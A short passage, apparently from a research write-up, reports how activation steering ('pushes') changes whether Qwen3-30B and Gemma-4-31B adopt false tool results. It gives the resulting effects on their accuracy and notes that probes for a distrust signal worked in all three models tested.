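A small push helped Qwen3-30B without hurting its performance when tool results were correct. The full-strength push was the worst setting, although it would have looked best on adoption rate alone. It reduced the model's adoption of false results to nearly zero, but the model also lost almost all its ability to solve the problems, and 38 of the 100 runs with false results ended without a usable answer.

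For Gemma-4-31B, the push had the opposite of its intended effect. Reversing it at half strength left adoption almost unchanged (29%) but raised accuracy with false results from 17% to 36%. The researchers didn't measure accuracy with correct results for reversed pushes, so it isn't clear whether reversing the push lowers it. The same procedure evidently doesn't find a general signal for distrust in every model, even though the probes worked almost perfectly in all three.
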